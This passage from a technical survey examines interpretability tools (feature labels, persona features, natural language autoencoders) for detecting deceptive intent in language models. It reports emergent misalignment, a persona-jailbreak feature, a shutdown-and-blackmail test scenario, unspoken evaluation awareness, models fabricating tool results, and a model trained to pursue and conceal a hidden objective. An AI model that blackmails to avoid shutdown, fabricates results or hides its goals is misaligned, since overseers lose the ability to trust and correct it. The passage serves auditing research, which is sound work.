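Output descriptions can also help find text that activates "dead" features, which are inactive on all the text researchers have tried. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma 2 and built 1,600 prompts for each from the tokens it promotes and suppresses. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream and 9% of those in the multilayer perceptrons. In 73% of the successful cases, a start-of-text marker followed by a single token was enough, while sentences written to fit the description worked in only 12%. Random tokens might also have activated some of these features.

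### Descriptions from weights and circuits

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' first method, WeightLens, works from the model's weights, without an explainer or a collection of text. It applies to transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate the computation of a whole multilayer perceptron instead of rebuilding an activation. WeightLens finds tokens whose initial vectors match a feature's input direction unusually well, and adds tokens linked to strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the model on the candidate tokens and keeps those that activate the feature.

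This method produced descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. It works only for features that certain tokens reliably activate, so it suits import features but would miss deceptive intent. The features it couldn't describe also tended to get poor labels when they were labeled from the text that activates them.

The second method, CircuitLens, is more promising for features that depend on context. It traces which earlier tokens contributed to a feature's activation through attention, and which later tokens the feature made more likely. The explainer receives only those tokens, with passages grouped by the internal routes they share. One feature was active on a puzzling variety of things. Tracing showed that each had been mentioned before or came with a word such as "this" or "former". For the invented denial feature, a trace might lead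 from "No, I did not copy that file" back to the message that recorded the copying.

These descriptions didn't predict steering well. Every method, including ordinary labels, scored low on whether a feature moved the output in the described direction. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think a single transcoder feature usually has too small an effect on the output because other parts of the model do the same thing.

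*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* applies a similar analysis to SAEs. It counts a feature as semantic if its ten most promoted tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and its effect is concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B met this definition. These shares depend on the cut-offs, which the researchers set at the median values for one layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from near zero in the first layers to more than half in the last, while features that recognised particular input tokens were common in early layers and almost disappeared in later ones.

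The same paper identifies features that direct attention in the next layer. Some change which earlier positions a token draws information from, and others make their own position more likely to be used. Removing such a feature typically changed the attention it was supposed to affect at least nine times as much as removing a comparison feature did. These features can have a precise role without matching recognisable tokens in the input or output.

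### Persona features

The best evidence that researchers can find and describe an abstract feature comes from work on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer starts to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), GPT-4o was trained on incorrect car maintenance advice. When a user then asked it for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank.

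Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. DeLeeuw's team had searched for deception labels and found features that mostly failed to stop a model from lying. The OpenAI team started from the behaviour and read the activating text last:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 open-ended questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose average activation had increased most.
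2. They added each feature's direction to the original model at a fixed strength and kept the 40 features that made its answers most malicious.
3. They tried 15 strengths for each of the 40, and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. This left the ten features with the strongest effects.
4. They described these ten from their activating text and promoted tokens.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the team called the "toxic persona" feature, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters, including a war criminal and a scheming character in fan fiction. In chats, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training) that tell the model to adopt a persona. Its peak activation separated these from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with one of 0.93. Often, the individual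 tokens that activated one of the ten features had no obvious connection to its concept, which became visible only over longer stretches of text.

Adding the toxic persona direction made the original GPT-4o malicious, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The increase in the feature's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from the others. The feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the model's answers showed any misalignment. Adding the direction to the original model made the bad advice in the training data easier to predict, which may be why fine-tuning strengthens the feature.

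In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the features whose activation had fallen most in misaligned models. One was most active on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all of these models. Many of the features that restored good behaviour had little effect when suppressed in the original model, so the effect of restoring a feature does not show what suppressing it would do.

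Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the approach on four openly available models. They read the labels of the features that had changed most, picked 25 to 39 per model that sounded relevant, and steered with each. The table compares the highest share of misaligned answers from steering with one feature, while keeping incoherent answers to at most 10%, with the highest share from fine-tuning.

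| Model | Features tested | Features that caused misalignment | Best single feature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The steering results give some support to ordinary labels. In the three smaller models, steering with features chosen by label produced an average of 2.2% to 4.6% misaligned answers at the features' best strengths, while randomly chosen features from the same lists produced 0.2% or less. Still, about four in five of the features chosen by label didn't cause misalignment. How much a feature's activation increased didn't predict its steering effect, and some features that were among the best at causing misalignment were poor at removing it.

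Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the successful features. The top documents for sarcasm features covered many topics and genres but shared an ironic or mocking tone. An abstract feature can therefore have a clear description even when the texts that activate it have no common subject.

Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the bad behaviour was and could produce it reliably, and the fine-tuning was brief, so the features behind the behaviour were likely to stand out. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would have none of these advantages.

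A toxic persona also differs from deceptive intent, since a model that openly proposes a bank robbery is malicious but isn't hiding anything. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more false answers. Steering with one of the sarcasm features did increase false answers, but sarcasm normally isn't meant to be believed.

### Promoted words are still a token pattern

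The toxic persona feature promotes "killing", "attackers" and "executions", which fit its description. The "sarcastic advice" feature promotes "align", "preferably" and "mission", and one of the features for answering questions promotes "Member", "Brad" and "Nobody". A reader could not work out the roles of the last two features from these lists alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can describe only what the model's vocabulary can express.

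A feature for deceptive intent might not promote any particular words. Suppose that amplifying it adds $\delta$ to the score of whichever answer the model represents as false, and subtracts $\delta$ from the score of the true one. If "no" is the false answer to half the test questions and the true answer to the rest, its average change is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(-\delta) = 0$$

The same holds for "yes". TokenChange would list neither word, even if the feature determined every answer. VocabProj would do no better, because it gives each token one fixed score.

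In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and compared the changes in token scores. Few features had a consistent effect. The effects varied most for features associated with operations such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the correct word changes each time. Features for stable facts, such as which country a city is in, had more regular effects. This contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the fact features through interventions on the model's answers and the operation features by their activity.

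Describing the steered output as a whole avoids some of the limits of a word list. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) give a vision-language model a blank image, amplify one visual feature and ask the model what it sees. They got their best results by combining this method with images that activate the feature.

Steering results can also mislead, because a direction may have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tested a Qwen feature labelled as an AI's disclaimers about itself. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers about its identity contained a disclaimer. At a moderate strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of these answers were fully coherent. At twice that strength, the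 disclaimers were gone. A Gemma feature produced a cleaner switch, from disclaimers to speaking as "we". Each label described only one of several styles that the same direction could produce.

Steering can also remove a behaviour by disrupting the model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering with a random feature cut refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that standard checks for repetition and length failed to detect breakdown in some answers whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

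### Evidence for an abstract role

Removing a feature in situations where the model lies without any steering would give better evidence that the feature represents deceptive intent, because it tests the feature at its normal strength. Removing equally active features unrelated to lying would show whether the effect is specific. With the feature removed, the model should still write well and answer ordinary questions correctly.

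Tests of whether a feature represents intent to deceive should include situations where lying requires opposite answers. In one, the model copied a file and benefits from denying it. In another, it skipped a backup and benefits from claiming it made one. If the feature represents intent, removing it should change a false "no" to "yes" in the first case and a false "yes" to "no" in the second. A feature that only promotes denials could explain only the first change. Removing an intent feature should also make true but misleading answers less misleading, and it should have no effect when the model recites a lie from a script.

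The researchers would then tell the model that the user has already read the logs, so a lie could no longer fool anyone. If the model treats this as true, the feature should become less active. A description that mentions intent would be justified if it predicted these results on new prompts better than a list of promoted words did.

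## Language models trained to describe activations

Methods that describe a feature by its effects still need a feature to start from, and a model may represent deceptive intent without having a feature for it. Some researchers instead train a language model to describe a whole activation in words, so they don't have to pick out a direction or collect the text that activates it first.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a common way to train one. Researchers plant a property in a conversation with an instruction, such as a request to bring up paradoxes from quantum mechanics, and take activations from later in the conversation. They insert these activations into the oracle's input, ask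 how the assistant engages the user, and train the oracle to give the answer they already know. An auditor can later ask a new question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?"

Researchers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. A question also hints at its own answer, so an oracle asked whether a model inferred that its user spoke Russian might answer yes just because that sounds plausible. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%. One oracle explained a reply about electronic locks with an invented story about a memorable brand name. They think their minimal training recipe made both problems worse.

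Their main method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), needs neither questions nor known answers. Anthropic published it in May 2026 and has used it to audit its Claude models before release.

### From an activation to text and back

An NLA is a pair of language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a text $z$ of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt version:

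$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

The verbaliser (AV) receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with the activation in place of one token's embedding. The reconstructor (AR) is a copy of the model that stops at the layer the activation came from, usually about two thirds of the way through. It reads the explanation, and a learned linear map and offset turn its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original activation.

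Plain copies make poor verbalisers, because they have never received an activation in place of a word and respond with nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, in which they cut passages of text at random points and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what comes before each cut. They prompt Opus to list the features a language model would be "thinking about" to predict what comes next. The verbaliser then learns to write these summaries from the activations at the cuts, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This means the verbaliser first learns to describe a model's thoughts from Opus's guesses, which are based only on the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

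Reinforcement learning follows. In the openly released NLAs, the verbaliser writes a group of explanations for the same activation, and each receives the reward $r_j = -\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z_j)\rVert_2^2$. Training makes an explanation more likely if its reward is above the group's average $\bar r$, in proportion to

$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \bar r}{s_r}$$

where $s_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. Nothing in the reward requires readable English, so a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to the style it learned in the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved.

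The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation $\bar h$ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. The warm start reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reach 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.7, the explanations miss 30% of the variation, and the score doesn't show what is in that 30%. If deceptive intent accounted for 1% of the variation, explanations that never mentioned it could still score 0.7.

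The two models could also have developed a private code that only looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

### One activation instead of many passages

A verbaliser receives one activation from one token, without the source passage or other examples, whereas a token-pattern explainer compares dozens of passages. The verbaliser describes whatever it can find in that activation, so cases of deception don't need to share any words.

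This could help with the invented denial feature, whose explainer never received the earlier facts that the denials contradicted. The model itself had processed the whole conversation, so its activation at the word "No" may contain information about those facts, which a verbaliser could include in its description.

In some ways, an NLA explanation is less useful than a good feature label. It describes a single activation, so it provides no testable predictions about new text. It also doesn't identify the direction that carried the information, so an auditor can't monitor that direction later. Explaining each activation requires generating about 500 tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

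The verbaliser still depends on patterns across many texts, because it learned from them which words go with which activations. About 95% of the text used for the Claude NLAs resembled ordinary pretraining documents, which probably contain few examples of a language model deceiving its user. However, verbalisers can go beyond their training text. In an audit covered in the next section, one verbaliser's output mentioned a model's hidden objective, although no document in the NLA's training data described it.

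### Testing for unspoken evaluation awareness

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to blackmail him, and in one transcript its reasoning never mentioned a test. The NLA explanations for that transcript included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

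Nobody can check such a statement directly against what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect the belief and checked whether the explanations changed too. For each transcript, they generated explanations for 50 random tokens from the model's replies. They counted the transcript as showing awareness of an evaluation if another model judged that at least one of the explanations did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

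By this measure, Opus showed awareness of being evaluated in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of these 10, its output never mentioned being evaluated. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of real work in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

The low rate in the controls matters more than the 97% agreement, because checking 50 explanations gives the grader 50 chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share $p$ of explanations and its errors are independent, the share of transcripts wrongly flagged is

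$$1-(1-p)^{50}$$

If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 explanations is 5% when one explanation in a thousand is wrong and 39% when one in a hundred is. The control rate for ordinary coding work is also uncertain, since 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation with a rate just above 5% therefore isn't clearly different from ordinary coding work.

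The researchers next steered the model with directions that separate a prompt about undergoing testing from a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, the NLA measure rose when they steered towards evaluation and fell when they steered away. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they added the directions at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads. The verbaliser may simply have described the added directions.

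In the last test, Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. One chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The chemistry rewrite also removed the exam layout, so a measure that responded to benchmark format would have fallen too.

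Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the same objection to all three tests. They accept that some internal state differs between evaluations and real use, but argue that it could represent artificial prompts or benchmark formatting instead of a belief about being tested. Under the grading rules, an explanation counted as aware if it described a coding problem as consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark. But a model could recognise where a problem came from without concluding that anyone was testing it.

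Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that their measure is not calibrated. A result of 20% doesn't mean that the model thinks it is in an evaluation 20% of the time, and the threshold for counting a transcript, one explanation in 50, was arbitrary. They recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. It can also miss awareness that the model expresses in its output. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the output did. Even explanations for tokens right next to the model's written suspicions did not mention them.

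### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Since the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can edit an explanation and use the result to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a prompt in which the user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number without the formula, but almost always gave an even one when it was included. Opus never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the NLA explanations.

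The researchers took explanations from the token that closed the formula and changed the wording so that even numbers brought a penalty. They then steered with the difference between the two reconstructions:

$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{edited}}) - \mathrm{AR}(z_{\text{original}})$$

They averaged the direction over five explanations and added it only at that token. Opus gave odd numbers more often than with a random direction, and every answer was still a number.

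An earlier experiment changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in explanations of a half-written rhyme. This edit often changed the rhyme too, but the resulting direction might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. In the second experiment, the model chose an odd or even number, and making the word "penalty" more likely would not directly favor either. The second experiment is therefore better evidence that the edited text affected how the model treated the incentive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief that existed before the model chose a number.

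Šekrst and Geld point out that the added direction might work like a new instruction, in which case the original state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. The experiment also tests the reconstructor more directly than the verbaliser, because the reconstructor might turn "penalty" into a working direction even if the original explanation was wrong. Making the same edit to a human-written explanation would show how much the verbaliser contributed.

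The behaviour was fragile. Changing the reward size strongly affected how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the setup through Anthropic's public interface.

### Do activation readers only recover the input?

An activation contains a lot of information about the text that produced it. A model trained to describe activations could reconstruct the gist of that text and then answer from its own knowledge, as if it had been given the text. Its answers might be correct without revealing anything more about the model under study than the text itself would.

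Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* using two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations from a whole passage. They define "privileged" information as information that can be obtained from a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. They compared both methods with a model that received only the original text, using questions from earlier studies, such as which currency a country uses.

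| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Neither reader was more accurate on average than the text-only model, so good results on these questions can't show that a reader has found privileged information. Li and colleagues then trained another model to rebuild the input text from Llama's activations and had an ordinary model answer the questions from the rebuilt text. The ordinary model was right about currencies 82% of the time, compared with 78% for LIT at the same layer. LIT was better at identifying which sport an athlete played, at 83% compared with 76%.

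To separate the reader's knowledge from the target's, the researchers fine-tuned target models on biographies of invented people. LIT named the country of origin correctly 72% of the time when a person's traits fitted common associations with the name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the traits. With invented countries, foods and games, both readers scored zero on every trait, although the target had learned them. In the reverse test, where only the reader had learned the invented biographies, LIT still gave the "correct" traits 12% to 45% of the time, so it was reporting things the target didn't know.

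The zero scores may partly reflect how little usable information the activations contained about the traits. In a related test with at most ten possible answers for each trait, a linear probe trained on the target's activations got only 18% to 38% right. But a faithful reader would have reported that it couldn't determine the trait, instead of guessing as these readers did.

Li and colleagues did not test NLAs. A verbaliser has a harder task in one respect, because it receives a single activation and so has less of the input to work from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that this gives it less opportunity to make its own inferences, but they concede that it could still describe things the activation doesn't contain. In their tests of whether explanations improve during training, a model given the full text would probably have scored well on every task.

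An activation reader that only recovers the text couldn't tell the three Slugmasters apart, because their transcripts are identical. A fair test of an NLA would use pairs like the two models in Hollinsworth's experiment, which both denied having a goal that only one of them had.

### Confabulation

NLA explanations often contain false claims about the text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were correct more often than isolated ones. They therefore look for repeated themes and put less trust in details. But they could test these rules only on claims about the text. It is unknown whether the rules also hold for claims about what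 a model intends, and repetition does not rule out a systematic mistake, which would also recur.

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common confabulation is in four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A language model split each explanation into separate claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For example, one passage contained a singer's real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the explanation contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead. Some of the unsupported claims may have described the open model's predictions about what came next, which the source text couldn't confirm.

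The same explanations were still informative. Another model that read only the explanations correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text's topic, grammar and other properties. It also picked the true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

Training rewards explanations that help the reconstructor, and false claims can help it. For example, naming the wrong king from the right dynasty might move its estimate closer to the true activation than naming no king would. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, and removing false claims related to the text hurt it more than removing unrelated ones. The confabulation rate in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat during training, although the deletion results suggest it should have fallen. In three NLAs that Lek and colleagues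 trained, false and unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Suppose that an activation $H$ and its estimate $u$ both have length 1. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert H-u\rVert_2^2 \mid z\big] = 2 - 2\,u\cdot\mu(z), \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[H\mid z]$$

The best estimate points in the direction of $\mu(z)$, which leaves an error of $2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert$. The explanation therefore affects the best possible score only through the average of the activations that fit it. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. An explanation that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but right and left still average to zero, so the error remains 2 and including this information does not improve the verbaliser's score.

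In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and has to remove the noise. An explanation that rules out "up" and "down" now helps, because the noisy copy may otherwise be equally close to "right" and "up". In three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information while limiting the growth in confabulation. The new reward still doesn't measure whether a claim is true.

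### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from describing what it does in the model. In their example, an explanation includes words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", along with the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The words alone might be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. That claim could then be wrong without much effect on the score, even though it is the part an auditor cares about.

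An experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, October 2026) supports this distinction. Denamganaï took explanations from one released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and altered them, in one case changing only "trademark" to "copyright". He used the reconstructor to turn the original and altered texts into activations, then compared which was closer to the true activation.

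The original explanation won all 320 comparisons against explanations of other conversations. It won between 56% and 64% of comparisons against altered versions of itself, depending on whether one, two or four claims had changed. When one claim had changed, it won 60%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

The geometry explains why one word matters so little. The reconstructor's estimate is already about 22 degrees away from the true activation. Changing a word moves the estimate by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to that error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

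$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ \times \cos 1.6^\circ$$

which gives about 22.06 degrees. The false claim therefore adds roughly 0.06 degrees, and this is also what Denamganaï measured. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true added 1.78 degrees on average, so the reconstructor reacted more to new wording than to a new falsehood.

The test favored the NLA in one respect, because it could compare the reconstructor's estimates with the true activation, which a human auditor never has. But it may also have been unfair to the NLA, because Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true. Lek and colleagues found that 93% of the claims from Anthropic's released NLA for the same model were unsupported or contradicted, so many comparisons may have been between two false claims, with no reason to expect the original to win. Choosing only claims that the conversation confirms would fix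 this.

All the altered claims were about the conversation, so anyone could have checked them by reading it. The experiment doesn't test the harder question of how well an NLA distinguishes "the model wants to mislead the user" from "the model misremembers."

### Knowledge, fabrication and hints

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, November 2026) reported tests closer to what auditors need. Bazzani and Mossing began with things that Qwen3-8B might infer from a text but fail to state: a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, and the native language of someone writing an essay in English. They removed texts that gave the answer away.

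Qwen answered 32 wordings of each question, once from the text and once from NLA explanations of its own activations on that text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost every wording. The NLA therefore brought out information that Qwen did not report when it read the text directly, which is evidence that explanations can do more than repeat what the same model could already say about its input.

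Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, was far more accurate than Qwen when given only the text. A capable enough model could therefore get the information from the text, and an auditor with access to Opus would have had less need for the NLA. Auditors of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use, but those models may also state more explicitly in their text.

It is also unclear how much Qwen used these attributes. As with a probe, the verbaliser's success shows only that the activations contained the information. The verbaliser may have learned which traits of a writer to mention from the warm-start summaries, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote.

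The fabrication test comes closest to deception. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up a result and didn't admit it. Some explanations of activations from the invented passages contained phrases such as "mock license records". The grader flagged only about 1% of explanations from honest transcripts. Averaging activations over a longer stretch made such phrases more common, until the stretch extended beyond the invented passage. This suggests that the signal is spread over the whole passage rather than limited to one word.

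If Qwen represents a record as fake while presenting it as real, that is part of deceptive intent, but the explanations would also have to show that Qwen wanted the user to believe the record was real. The broken tool is also visible in the transcript, so a careful reader might reach the same conclusion. Results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing did not use this test to compare NLAs.

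For the last test, the researchers showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When Qwen chose the marked wrong answer, they removed the square and asked again to see whether it would have given that answer anyway. A judge then had to use NLA explanations from the final square to tell 438 cases where the square changed the answer from 438 where it didn't. This is a small version of a common audit question, whether a model repeated a user's mistake to please the user or because it was mistaken too.

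They also built an improved NLA. Its verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. A short final stage of training rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. Most scores rose, and claims about the text became substantially more accurate. When they applied the penalty throughout training instead, the explanations made fewer false claims, mainly by becoming vague.

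Results on the hint test did not improve with the better NLA, or after the first 100 of 500 training steps. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would do under a different prompt, and cite a larger experiment on that question in support.

### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to test what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B read a program with a function called `randomNum(max, min)` and misstated the range of numbers it could return in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had caused the error.

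They turned such experiments into 1,294 predictions for Gemma, each that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. A prediction counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points, and as false if it was at most 15. A second model received the transcript and estimated the probability that the prediction was true. In some runs it could also question an activation oracle, read NLA explanations, or see the labels of active SAE features at tokens of its choice. The table gives the AUROCs.

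| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With SAE labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini's predictions worse. The result was the same with more tool calls and with a second target model, Qwen3-8B. NLAs therefore had no advantage here over token-pattern labels, and neither was better than reading the conversation alone.

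NLA explanations made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would make no difference. Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that mattered and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. In one earlier run, Gemma had looked up a Twitch channel the user never mentioned, "xqc", after copying the name from an unrelated tool's default setting. The NLA explanations referred to famous streamers, so Opus wrongly treated the default setting as irrelevant.

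Explanations usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, explanations explicitly stated the causal link in only three cases. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the activations may not contain the link, or that they may contain it but current tools fail to extract it. Finding it might also require access to the model's weights.

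The result matters for deceptive intent because evidence of intent comes largely from how a model would behave if its situation changed. However, it applies to behaviour caused by something in the prompt, which researchers with access to the model can test directly by editing the prompt. A goal learned in training is different, because an explanation may mention something that appears nowhere in the conversation.

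Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. Their best example is an early version of Opus 4.6 that answered an English message in Russian. NLA explanations referred to Russian long before the reply, which led the team to faulty training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described this behaviour and three others from the same work to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among a model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The descriptions came from people who already knew the causes, which may have made guessing easier.

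Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour. After training, Qwen3-8B did about as well as Opus did from the transcript. But Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the same data about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well as Qwen did. Qwen also matched Llama at predicting Llama's behaviour, so neither model seemed to use anything that another model trained on the same data lacked.

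## Evidence from audits of trained models

Karvonen's predictors knew which behaviour and which edit to consider, but an auditor often starts with only a model that may have a problem. To measure how much a tool helps, researchers plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators who haven't been told about it can find it.

### A model with a hidden objective

The best-studied planted problem is in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Marks and colleagues made in 2025. This version tries to do whatever it believes reward models score highly, whether or not the user wants it. Reward models score replies in place of human judges, and developers often use them to train language models.

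Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired this objective. It first trained on text that included invented documents about an imaginary academic paper, supposedly by a research group at the University of Oxford. The paper lists 52 preferences that all reward models are supposed to share, ranging from harmless ones, such as liking recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

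A user who asks the model for enough recipes may notice that it adds chocolate to them. To win the auditing game, an investigator has to discover that the model knows this habit and its others exploit errors in reward models. Like deceptive intent, this root cause has no token signature in the model's replies, since a recipe for a chocolate omelette and a medical answer that never mentions doctors share no words that would reveal it. It does have a clear token signature in the planted documents, which are explicitly about reward models.

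### SAEs with and without the planted documents

In Anthropic's 2025 paper *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, language models played the auditing game. An agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypotheses, and combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning.

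Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. They worry that the first kind of SAE is mainly a complicated way to search for incriminating data. Such a search might fail in a real audit, where that data could be very rare or the model could have formed its objective from many harmless documents.

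In their own test in May 2026, the researchers trained an SAE and an NLA only on generic text. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the published game.

| Text used to train the tool | With an SAE | With an NLA |
|---|---|---|
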